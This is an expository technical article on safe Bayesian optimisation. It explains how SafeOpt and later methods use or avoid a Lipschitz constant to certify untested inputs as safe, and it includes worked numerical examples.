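# The Lipschitz-constant assumption in safe Bayesian optimisation: how it is used, how it is estimated, and what happens when it is wrong

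## Background: optimising an unknown function without unsafe tests

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding a good setting of a system by experiment when some settings would do harm. The system may be a robot controller, a chemical process or a medical stimulator. Nobody knows in advance how its performance depends on the setting, each trial takes time and causes wear, and a bad trial can break the equipment or hurt a patient. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem in its present form in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm on which many later methods build. SafeOpt relies partly on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast performance can change as the setting changes, to decide which untried settings are safe. Researchers disagree about whether a user can supply such a number and whether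 safety should depend on it at all.

### The problem

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) uses a pendulum balanced on a moving cart as its teaching example. A controller with four adjustable gains pushes the cart so that the pendulum stays upright while the cart follows jumps in a reference position. Three of the gains are fixed, and the fourth is tuned between −10 and −2. Each experiment consists of picking a value for the fourth gain, running the cart for 30 seconds and computing a single cost from the recorded motion. The score to maximise is the negative of this cost. Two runs with the same gain give slightly different scores because disturbances and sensor errors vary. Some controller settings make the system unstable, and an operator may have to stop the run before the hardware breaks.

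In general terms there is a set D of possible inputs and an unknown function f that assigns a true score to each. In round t the algorithm chooses an input x_t and receives a noisy value y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t. It should find an input with a high score in few rounds, and in every round it must respect

f(x_t) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The condition concerns the true score. A safe gain can give a reading below h through bad luck, and an unsafe one can give a reading above it. (Stenger and colleagues put the constraint on the noisy reading instead, which is a harsher demand: if the noise has no upper limit, no setting meets it with certainty.) Since the algorithm sees only noisy data, most methods promise safety with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, for a small δ that the user picks.

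Safety and performance can be different quantities. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose shortest path may pass close to an obstacle. The paper presents a version of SafeOpt that handles several safety functions in addition to the performance score, and tests it on a quadrotor. Each safety function needs its own assumptions, so the difficulty already arises with a single function.

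Constrained Bayesian optimisation is a milder, related problem in which only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint, and the search may violate it on the way. A common method multiplies the expected improvement from a test by the estimated probability that the tested input is feasible, so it can still choose an input of doubtful feasibility if the expected gain is large. This is often acceptable. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) recommends the method for bioprocess engineering, where missing a quality target is typically a matter of feasibility rather than danger. The method is unsuitable for a nerve stimulator, because slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, according to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. *Safe Learning and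 Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) places such problems on one scale according to their failure budget, the number of unsafe tests that the user can tolerate. The budget can be large for a computer simulation, where a crash does little harm, and is zero for safe Bayesian optimisation in the strict sense.

### Why data alone cannot make an untested input safe

Suppose an engineer has tested ten gains, all of which scored well above h, and wants to know whether an eleventh gain between two of them would also score above h. The engineer cannot work this out from the ten scores alone, because some functions that pass through all ten stay above h at the eleventh gain and others fall below it, however close the neighbouring gains are. More tests would narrow the gaps, but the same would be true of any gain still untested.

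Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and they add two things to make it possible. The first is a seed set S_0 of inputs that the user knows to be safe before the first experiment, since otherwise even the first test could be unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a simulation or domain knowledge can often supply a setting that is safe but performs badly. The second is an assumption about how f varies, so that a test at one input gives information about nearby inputs. Even with both, the algorithm may never reach the best input in D, because unsafe inputs can lie between that input and the seed set.

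### The Lipschitz constant

The most direct assumption of this kind is an inequality:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′,

where d measures the distance between two inputs. The smallest number for which the inequality holds is the Lipschitz constant of f, here written L\*. A user who does not know L\* gives the algorithm some number L, the Lipschitz bound, which is valid if it is at least as large as L\*.

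The inequality can be shown on a graph of f. From the score of a tested input, a line falls away on each side at rate L, and f cannot go below these lines. Any input where the lines are still above h is therefore safe, even if nobody has tested it. With two gains instead of one, the lines become a cone.

Suppose the gain −6 has a score of exactly 5, the threshold h is 3, and L is 4 points per unit of gain. The cone falls by 2 points over half a unit, so every gain from −6.5 to −5.5 is safe. At −5.2 the cone guarantees only 1.8, so the algorithm cannot certify that gain, even though its true score may well be 6. If the measurement can be off by 0.4, the cone has to start at 4.6, and the certified interval shrinks to 0.4 units on either side of −6. If the score is exact but the true constant is 8, the score at −5.5 could be as low as 1, and an algorithm using L = 4 would still certify that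 gain. SafeOpt repeats this cone step from each newly certified input, using a statistical lower bound in place of the exact score.

L\* is a single number for the whole of D, set by the steepest slope anywhere in it. If a score changes by at most 1 point per unit from −10 to −3 and then drops by 20 points per unit where the pendulum begins to fall, L\* is 20 everywhere. The algorithm may then step only 0.1 units from the gain −6, although the local slope would justify a step of 2. The steepest part may also lie among the unsafe inputs, where no one is allowed to measure it.

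The value of L also depends on the units of the inputs and scores. Stenger and colleagues advise users to rescale every input to the range from 0 to 1 and the scores to a standard deviation of 1, which is sound numerical practice but changes L. Rescaling the gain, whose range is 8 units wide, turns L = 4 into 32; if the scores had a standard deviation of 2, rescaling them as well brings it to 16. With several inputs, the distance measure also matters. For a score that rises by 3 points per unit of each of two gains, L\* is about 4.2 with straight-line distance, 3 if distance is the sum of the two differences, and 6 if it is the larger of them. A bound taken from another project, or from a simulation with different scaling, can therefore look reasonable but be wrong by a large factor.

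### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly f can change between inputs, but it does not predict the values of f. Bayesian optimisation gets predictions from a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process (GP), which gives a prediction μ_t(x) and a standard deviation σ_t(x) for every input x after t measurements. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses both to choose the next test, for instance by maximising the prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation, without checking whether the input is safe.

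The model rests on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that tells the GP how strongly the scores at two inputs are related. Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*, give the standard formulas. For the widely used squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Two inputs one length scale apart have a kernel value of 0.61, and at three length scales it has fallen to 0.01. The prediction and its variance are

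μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ Y_t,

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Y_t is the list of measured scores, K_t is the table of kernel values between all tested inputs, and k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the tested inputs. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the user assumes.

If a single test gives a score of 2, on a scale where 0 is average, and λ is 0.01, the model predicts 1.98 at the tested input, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One length scale away, it predicts 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, the prediction is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, almost the same as before the test. A test affects predictions over a smaller region when the length scale is short, which makes the model more cautious. Stenger and colleagues found that safe applications mostly use short length scales together with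 a Matérn kernel, a relative of the squared exponential that allows rougher functions.

With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the tests took place, because the measured scores Y_t do not appear in the second formula.

### Confidence bounds and the RKHS norm

To use the GP for safety, one turns it into a lower and an upper limit on the unknown function:

l_t(x) = μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x) and u_t(x) = μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x).

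These are the confidence bounds, and the multiplier β_t is the scaling factor. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the bounds must hold for all inputs and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. An interval that is right 95 per cent of the time at any one input is not enough, because the algorithm uses the bounds at every input in every round, and a single error can lead to an unsafe test. The probability is over the measurement noise. The function is fixed, and the guarantee must hold for that function, not for an average over functions that are plausible under the GP.

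No fixed multiplier β_t is large enough for every function. If f and 10f are tested without noise at the same inputs, the prediction errors are ten times as large for 10f, but the standard deviations are the same because they do not depend on the scores. The user therefore has to limit the functions under consideration.

The customary limit uses the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i), and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of such a sum is

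‖f‖ = √( Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) ),

and it grows with the size of the function and with its roughness relative to the kernel. Consider a function that has to take the value +1 at one input and −1 at another. With the squared exponential kernel, its norm must be at least 1.4 if the two inputs are three length scales apart, 2.3 at one length scale and 8.1 at a quarter of one. The same change over a shorter distance costs more norm. The norm is therefore related to steepness, but it is a different quantity from L\*, and its value changes whenever the user changes the kernel.

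Without noise, the GP's standard deviation at an input equals the largest prediction error there over all functions of norm 1, a result presented in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025). If the norm of f is at most B, the error is therefore at most B σ_t(x), which is the form *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) uses. The confidence bounds then hold with β_t = B, and any smaller multiplier would fail for some function whose norm is at most B.

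Noise adds a second term. Fiedler and colleagues trace the following type of bound to a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, and *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit* (2026) states it in this form for a setting with several users:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

R describes the spread of the noise. If the errors average zero and none exceeds a noise bound E, then R = E is a valid choice. The determinant det grows as measurements accumulate, and it grows faster when the measurements are far apart.

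For the single measurement above, with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β_t ≈ 5.7, of which 3.7 comes from the noise. SafeOpt's original formula gives a multiplier of about 260 for the same example, after accounting for two differences in notation. Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as the square root of their β_t, and their B bounds the squared norm. A safe set computed with such a large multiplier would hardly ever grow.

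Even the newer formula is loose far from the data. In the example it allows values up to 5.7 in either direction there, although a norm of at most 2 already rules out anything beyond 2. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, attribute this to the formula scaling up the GP's standard deviation to cover the noise as well, which overstates the effect of noise where there are no measurements. They compute the two parts separately, and their uncertainty regions were smaller than those from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in all their comparisons of region size. Their bound still contains B. Stenger and colleagues report that in practice most users skip the calculation and set β_t to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often voids the guarantee even where the resulting behaviour is cautious.

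### What the user has to supply

Some of the ingredients are choices, or things that an engineer can check before the search begins. Repeated runs at one safe setting, for example, give a fair idea of the noise. The kernel, B and L are different, because they are claims about inputs that nobody has tested. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the dilemma for B, where too high a value makes the search overly cautious and too low a value may make it unsafe, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) rates L as no easier to estimate than the norm. Methods differ in which of the following they require:

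- a seed set S_0 of inputs that are safe to test at the start;
- the safety threshold h and, for guarantees that hold with high probability, the accepted failure probability δ;
- a kernel, including its length scale;
- an upper limit B on the RKHS norm of f under that kernel;
- a limit on the noise, either its spread R or the largest possible error E;
- a Lipschitz bound L, together with the distance measure and the scaling for which it holds.

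## The SafeOpt view: a known Lipschitz bound combined with confidence bounds

SafeOpt uses the GP's confidence bounds to put a range on the true score at inputs it has already classified as safe, and it uses the Lipschitz constant L to infer which nearby inputs are also safe. Sui and colleagues treat L as known and require the set D of possible inputs to be finite.

### One round of the algorithm

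At the start of round t, SafeOpt uses all the measurements so far to compute the interval μ ± β_t σ for every input. It then intersects this interval with those from all earlier rounds. The lower and upper ends of the intersection are l_t(x) and u_t(x), and SafeOpt computes them without using L. For a seed, the intersection starts from [h, ∞), because the user already knows the seed is safe. For any other input, it starts from the whole real line.

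Without the intersection, an input could lose its certification when its interval moves down after a low reading or widens because β_t grows. The ends of the intersection can only move towards each other, so the safe set never shrinks. If every interval contains the true score, so does the intersection. But if a lower bound is too high in one round, the algorithm keeps using it for the rest of the run.

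L first enters when SafeOpt updates the safe set. An input x′ belongs to S_t if some x in S_{t−1} satisfies

l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the cone step, starting from l_t(x). The supporting input x must already be in the safe set, but the algorithm need not have tested it, because the GP gives a lower bound there too. (Sui and colleagues also mention a variant that accepts x′ when its own lower bound is at least h.)

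L enters again when SafeOpt looks for expanders. A safe input x is an expander if at least one input x′ outside S_t satisfies

u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The formula is the same, but with the upper bound in place of the lower one. It describes the best case, in which the score at x is as high as the confidence bounds allow. If x could not certify anything new even then, testing it will not enlarge the safe set. For example, if h = 0, L = 5, l_t(x) = 0.8 and u_t(x) = 1.2, the algorithm certifies every input within 0.16 of x, and x is an expander if an uncertified input lies within 0.24 of x.

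SafeOpt also collects the possible maximisers, the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set:

u_t(x) ≥ max l_t(z) over all z in S_t.

If the confidence bounds hold, any other safe input must score lower than the best one. L affects this step only through the safe set.

SafeOpt next tests the expander or possible maximiser with the widest confidence interval, u_t(x) − l_t(x). The user can stop once none of these candidates has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt recommends x̂_t, the safe input with the highest lower bound.

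Testing expanders with low scores can help SafeOpt find higher ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that certifies inputs in the same way but always tests the safe input with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tested the low-scoring inputs at the edge of the safe set that would have let it certify better ones. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable score on average.

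### The reachable set

Since no safe algorithm can promise to find the best input in all of D, Sui and colleagues ask how far one could get from the seed set with a given L. Let ε be the accuracy to which the algorithm can learn the true score. The one-step reachability operator takes a set S of safe inputs and adds every input that could then be certified:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x′ in D : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S }.

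Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from S_0, enlarges the set until no more points are added. The final set is the closure R̄_ε(S_0), which is the reachable set for accuracy ε. SafeOpt's target is f\*_ε, the highest score in this set.

The definition of the reachable set contains the true function f, so the user cannot compute the set in advance. It also uses the L supplied by the user, not the true constant L\*, so a larger supplied L gives the algorithm an easier target.

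### Theorem 1

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues has these premises:

- f satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with the L given to the algorithm;
- the RKHS norm of f is at most B;
- the noise averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and never exceeds a known bound;
- the seed set is not empty, and every input in it is safe;
- β_t is large enough for the confidence bounds to hold at all inputs and in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

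Under these premises, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- f(x_t) ≥ h in every round t;
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f\*_ε − ε in every round from some round t\* onwards.

The safety half has a short proof. Suppose that the confidence bounds hold, which has probability at least 1 − δ. SafeOpt only tests inputs in S_t, and for every x′ in S_t there is an x in S_{t−1} for which

h ≤ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′), by the certification rule,

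l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′), because the confidence bounds hold,

f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′), because L is valid.

Together these lines give f(x′) ≥ h. This argument depends on the seeds being safe, because the starting interval [h, ∞) would be wrong for an unsafe seed.

The failure probability δ covers only the step that uses the confidence bounds. The step that uses L has no probability attached to it, because L is either valid or not, so even setting δ to one in a million gives no protection against a wrong L. Sui and colleagues point out that common kernels guarantee Lipschitz continuity, but this only means that some valid L exists, not that the user's value is valid.

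The near-optimality guarantee depends on the expanders. Suppose the reachability operator could still add an input x′ to the current safe set. Then some safe x has f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Since u_t(x) is at least f(x), x is an expander, and SafeOpt keeps testing until the intervals of all its candidates are at most ε wide. By then l_t(x) is at least f(x) − ε, which is high enough to certify x′. The safe set therefore keeps growing until it contains the whole reachable set, and the values of f at the possible maximisers are then also known to within ε.

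The safe set cannot grow for ever. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who give the proofs in full for the case of several safety functions, show that it always stays inside R̄_0(S_0), the reachable set for perfectly exact measurements. Each time it grows, it gains at least one input, so the number of inputs in R̄_0(S_0) limits how often this can happen. The same number appears in the definition of t\*, which is the smallest t with

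t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C · (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

Here σ is the noise level, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about f. This maximum grows slowly with t for common kernels.

In simulations, SafeOpt needs far fewer tests than this formula suggests. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50 by 50 grid of inputs and ran the algorithm from 100 seeds on each, with 100 tests per run. SafeOpt very rarely tested an input whose value was below the threshold, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation did so regularly. The result shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions fit, but it is weaker evidence that a user can supply L, because the researchers estimated L from other functions drawn from the same GP.

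### An example with three values of L

In this example, a single input runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so D has 21 members. The threshold is h = 0, the only seed is the input 0, and the accuracy is ε = 0.1. The true score is 1 from 0 to 0.3, falls by 5 points per unit to −0.5 at 0.6, then rises at the same rate to 1.5 at 1, so the true Lipschitz constant L\* is 5. The inputs from 0 to 0.50 and from 0.70 to 1 are safe, and those from 0.55 to 0.65 are unsafe.

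With L = 5, an input that scores 1 can certify others up to (1 − 0.1)/5 = 0.18 away, which is three grid steps. The operator extends the set from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.30 and then to 0.45. The score at 0.45 is 0.25, so that input can certify others only up to 0.03 away, which is less than one grid step. None of the earlier inputs can certify anything beyond 0.45 either, so the reachable set ends there. The input 0.50 is safe, with a score of exactly 0, but certifying it would require exact measurements.

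With L = 10, an input that scores 1 has a reach of 0.09, which covers only one grid step. The safe set grows by one input at a time and stops at 0.40, where the score of 0.5 gives a reach of 0.04.

With L = 20, the Lipschitz bound can certify points as safe only within 0.045 of the seed at 0. The nearest neighbour is at 0.05, so the safe set never grows beyond the seed.

With L = 20, SafeOpt would need a lower bound of 1 at the seed, equal to the true score there, to certify the input 0.05. A valid lower bound practically never gets that high with noisy data. But the upper bound at the seed stays at 1 or above, so the seed remains an expander. SafeOpt would keep testing the seed until the confidence interval there was narrow enough for the stopping rule, and would then recommend the seed.

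None of the three values leads to the best input, which is 1, because no valid L lets the search cross the unsafe dip. (With the invalid L = 2, the rule would certify inputs inside the dip.) The highest reachable score is therefore 1 for L = 5, 10 and 20. In this example, a larger L shrinks the set of certified inputs but doesn't lower the score, because the seed already lies on the plateau. If performance were a separate quantity that improved from 0 towards 0.45, the best usable setting would be 0.45 for L = 5, 0.40 for L = 10 and 0 for L = 20.

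### What an overestimated bound costs

Any L above L\* is valid, so the safety guarantee in Theorem 1 still holds when L is overestimated. A user who is unsure of L\* may therefore choose a very large L to be safe. The downside of doing so depends on whether the inputs form a grid.

On a grid with spacing Δ, the search can advance only if an input at the edge of the safe set can certify its nearest neighbour. That requires

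f(x) ≥ h + ε + L · Δ.

In the example, the edge of the safe set needs a score of at least 0.35 with L = 5, 0.6 with L = 10 and 1.1 with L = 20. No input near the seed scores 1.1, so the search cannot start with L = 20. With L = 18 the set still reaches 0.35, but with any larger L it stays at 0.

If the input can take any value between 0 and 1, steps can be arbitrarily small, so the cone reaches past the edge whenever the score there is above h + ε, however steep the cone is. For every L of at least 5, the reachable set extends to the input 0.48, where the score falls to 0.1, or arbitrarily close to it. A larger L makes each step shorter. On the falling stretch, each step covers a fraction 5/L of the remaining distance, which is half for L = 10 and a quarter for L = 20.

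| L | End of the reachable set on the grid | Steps to get there | Steps to pass 0.47 on a continuous domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Each step is one application of the operator. It may require several tests to raise the GP's lower bound at the new edge far enough, or none if the bound is already high enough there. Still, a larger L usually means more tests close to the edge of the safe set, which take time and cause wear.

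A finer grid helps, since only the product of L and the spacing matters. Halving the spacing to 0.025 lets the search with L = 20 reach 0.40, the same point as L = 10 on the original grid. This adds little computation when there is one input variable, but for a controller with four gains, halving the spacing in every direction multiplies the number of grid points by 16.

The finer grid also weakens the theorem by increasing the number of tests it requires. For the example with L = 5, R̄_0(S_0) contains the 11 inputs from 0 to 0.50. With a noise level of 0.1, the formula for t\* would then require about 2,080 tests even if β_t and γ_t were both as small as 1. With a spacing of 0.005, there would be 101 reachable inputs, and this figure would be more than eight times as large for the same function. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*,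 criticise this dependence on the size of the domain. Their own algorithm avoids both L and expanders, but it requires that the unknown function never decrease as one particular input, such as a drug dose, increases.

Theorem 1 compares the algorithm with the best score that the same L allows, so it does not show how much a large L lowers the achievable score. With L = 20, an algorithm that tests only the seed satisfies both of the theorem's guarantees. If two users run SafeOpt on the same machine, one with L = 5 and the other with L = 20, both can have a proof of near-optimality even though the second may have tested nothing beyond the seed.

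Even the exact constant can be restrictive, since the steepest slope in D limits the steps everywhere. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) raises this objection to SafeOpt, and adds that L stays fixed throughout the run, while the GP can adapt as data come in. According to the paper, the largest L that the assumptions on f allow is certain to be valid, but is typically so large that the safe set could hardly expand.

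### Later methods with the same rule

Several successors changed which inputs the algorithm tests but kept the way it certifies them. SafeOpt-MC, the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues for several safety functions, applies the cone rule to each function separately. An untested input must be certified for every function, but a different safe input can certify it for each one. The paper uses a single L to keep the notation simple but allows a separate one for each function. Separate values are better in practice if the functions have different scales, because a common L must be valid for the steepest function and is therefore an overestimate for the others.

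*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which gives each safety function its own L and divides the run into two stages. The first stage tests only expanders until the safe set stops growing. The second looks for the best input in that set with an ordinary optimisation method. This suits cases such as nerve stimulation, where a patient can first report on comfort alone. L still appears in both the certification rule and the definition of an expander.

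Both algorithms try to explore the whole reachable set, even where the scores are poor. GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) proposed in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, explores only as far as necessary. Another algorithm, which need not account for safety, proposes an input, and GoOSE runs safe tests to check whether it can be certified. GoOSE uses L to compute a pessimistic set of inputs that the lower bounds certify and an optimistic set of inputs that the upper bounds have not ruled out. When a proposal drops out of the optimistic set, GoOSE rejects it and requests another.

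GoOSE also applies the cone rule repeatedly within a round, until it adds no more inputs. If each input in a chain of 100 has a lower bound high enough to certify the next, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one round, whereas applying the rule once per round would take 99. This removes some of the delay that a large L causes on a continuous domain or a fine grid. Repeating the rule does not help when the cone fails to reach the nearest neighbour, as with L = 20 in the example.

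Safety can also change with time, for instance when a machine ages. TVSafeOpt, by Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, therefore asks for a further limit L(t), the most that a score can change at any fixed input between time t and the next time step. An input x certifies x′ only if

l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h.

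TVSafeOpt allows the safe set to shrink and stops if the set becomes empty. In a simulated example, SafeOpt kept treating its seed as safe at times when it had become unsafe, while TVSafeOpt detected the change. In a simulation of gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's extra caution left more of the truly safe settings uncertified. The method also requires the user to specify a limit on how much the function can change over time, as well as between inputs.

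The cone rule is still in use. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) builds its safe set as SafeOpt does, from intersected confidence intervals and Lipschitz continuity.

### The case for supplying L

The best argument for the SafeOpt view is that knowing a valid L can enlarge the set of inputs that one can certify as safe but never shrink it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves this for a method that guides a vehicle or robot through unknown surroundings. Without L, the method certifies every place where the lower confidence bound is at or above the threshold. Using L keeps all of those places, because the Lipschitz penalty is zero at distance zero, and may add others nearby. The added places are also safe if L is valid and the confidence bounds hold.

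Adding the Lipschitz bound can greatly enlarge the safe set when there are few data. In the earlier GP example, with a single test score of 2, a threshold of 0 and β_t = 2, the lower bound is about 1.78 at the tested input and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.82 length scales, so the GP alone cannot certify inputs farther away. If the user knows that the score changes by at most 1 point per length scale, the Lipschitz cone certifies inputs up to 1.78 length scales away, more than twice as far. The gain matters most to users who choose a short length scale out of caution.

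The size of the gain depends on where L comes from. An engineer may know from physics that a temperature cannot rise by more than a certain amount per unit of heating power, a limit that the kernel and B do not express. An L derived from the kernel and B rules out no further functions, because every function that satisfies the norm limit also satisfies that L. In the example just given, a norm of at most 2 implies a slope of at most 2 points per length scale. The cone then reaches 0.89 length scales instead of 0.82, a small gain that comes from slack in the confidence bounds.

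L also makes it possible to define complete exploration. The reachable set depends on f, L, the seeds and the accuracy, but not on the GP or the order of the tests, so one can prove that SafeOpt explores all of it. Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove for a version of the algorithm without L, although that version remains safe under the assumptions about B and the noise.

Researchers disagree about whether users have this extra knowledge. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* states that the Lipschitz constant of the safety function is known in many cases, while *Transductive Active Learning* states that it is typically unknown. Experiments by the researchers who developed these methods support the second position. Turchetta and colleagues used L to prove the guarantee for GoOSE but ran their experiments without L, because it is hard to estimate for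 an unknown function. Berkenkamp and colleagues also left L out when they tuned their quadrotor, and relied on the GP alone to keep it safe.

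## The view that confidence bounds suffice without a Lipschitz constant

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a quadrotor with a new version of SafeOpt that omits the cone step and certifies an input if the GP's lower bound there is high enough. Several later methods certify inputs in the same way. In a later paper on several safety functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a wrong L makes the search either too cautious or unsafe, and that the user already describes how fast f can vary by choosing a kernel, which is easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant.

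### Certifying an input by its own lower bound

The safe set in round t becomes

S_t = S_0 ∪ { x in D : l_t(x) ≥ h }.

With several safety functions, an input must pass the test for each one. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned this test as an addition to the cone rule, but the quadrotor version uses it as the only rule.

The proof of safety is one step shorter than SafeOpt's. Every tested input is either a seed or has l_t(x) ≥ h, so all tested inputs are safe if the confidence bounds hold. The proof requires no separate assumption about L, but it still requires the assumptions about the kernel, B and the noise.

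The variant also does not intersect each confidence interval with the earlier ones, so l_t(x) is the current μ − β_t σ. The safe set can therefore shrink, which SafeOpt's proof of full exploration does not allow. However, a lower bound that was too high in one round no longer carries over to later rounds.

The variant lacks that proof. Without L, whether the algorithm can certify an input depends on how the GP generalises from one particular set of noisy measurements.

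### Choosing tests without L

SafeOpt also used L to find expanders, so the variant needs another way to find them. For each safe input x, it adds a hypothetical measurement at x, equal to the upper bound u_t(x), to the data and recomputes the GP. If the new lower bounds certify at least one more input as safe, x is an expander.

In the earlier example with a single test score of 2, a threshold of 0 and β_t = 2, the GP certifies inputs up to 0.82 length scales from the test. At 0.8 length scales the upper bound is 2.82. Adding an imagined score of 2.82 there would move the edge of the safe set to almost 1.9 length scales. Repeating the original test with an imagined score of 2.18 would move the edge only to 0.85. Both inputs are expanders on a fine enough grid, but the GP's confidence interval is much wider at 0.8 length scales, so the algorithm tests there.

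The imagined score affects only the choice of the next test. The algorithm still certifies inputs using only real measurements, so an unrealistic guess wastes a test but does not make an unsafe input look safe. The procedure requires extra computation because the algorithm has to update the model separately for every candidate and then recheck the uncertified inputs. It also plans only one step ahead, so it ignores a test that would certify nothing by itself but would enable a second test to do so.

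*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero et al., 2022) replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a safe input x is an expander with an estimate of how much measuring at x would reveal about the safety of another input z. The GP gives a probability that z is unsafe, and the entropy of that probability measures the uncertainty about whether z is safe. The entropy is highest when the probability is one half and close to zero when the probability is near zero or one. The method, ISE, computes how much a measurement at x would reduce this entropy on average, and measures next at the safe x that offers the largest reduction for any single z.

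The exact average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by

ln 2 · exp( −(μ_t(z) − h)² / (π ln 2 · σ_t(z)²) ).

If the prediction at z lies two standard deviations above the threshold, the approximation gives an entropy of 0.110, and the exact value is 0.109. This formula lets ISE search a continuous domain without a grid.

ISE's guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the safe set stops growing and the GP's predictions in it stay bounded, the GP's variance falls below any chosen level everywhere in the safe set after finitely many tests. Bottero and colleagues do not show that the safe set has reached any particular size by then, and they leave a result like SafeOpt's to future work. ISE also does not use the score to be maximised, since its only task is to learn which inputs are safe.

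ITL, the method from *Transductive Active Learning*, takes the score into account when choosing tests. In each round it lists the inputs that might still be the best safe one. An input is listed if its upper bounds allow it to be both safe and at least as good as the best lower bound in the safe set. The list can include inputs that the algorithm is not yet allowed to test. ITL then tests the certified input whose measurement would leave the least uncertainty about the listed inputs taken together. It can compute this before the test because the GP's variances do not depend on the measured values. ITL therefore targets uncertified inputs only where a good score is still possible, and it can choose a test for its contribution to a later expansion of the safe set.

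ITL has a proof of near-optimality as well as safety. Even if the algorithm knew f exactly throughout the safe set, some standard deviation would remain at an uncertified input x. The algorithm can certify x only if the prediction there exceeds h by at least β_t times this remainder, which takes the place of the penalty L · d(x, x′) in SafeOpt. The paper shows that ITL comes within ε of the best score in the resulting reachable set, including on continuous domains, provided the uncertainty that safe tests can remove shrinks to zero. To prove that it does, the paper assumes that earlier tests never make a later test more informative. This holds exactly when the listed inputs include every input that may be tested, which they typically don't in safe optimisation. In other cases the paper relies on an approximate version of the condition.

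### The objection that L is global and too large

*Transductive Active Learning* objects to the size of a valid L, to keeping it fixed, and to using the same constant in every direction even if the score is much steeper in one than in another.

Suppose a score changes by at most 1 point per unit of one gain and by at most 20 points per unit of another. With straight-line distance, L has to be slightly above 20. If an input's lower bound is 2 points above h, the Lipschitz bound then guarantees safety only for changes of about 0.1 units in either gain, although the first gain alone could safely change by 2. A kernel with a separate length scale for each gain avoids this, but so would a distance measure that counts a unit of the second gain 20 times as heavily as a unit of the first. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that their theory holds for other distance measures. The problem therefore comes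 more from the usual choice of distance than from Lipschitz bounds in general.

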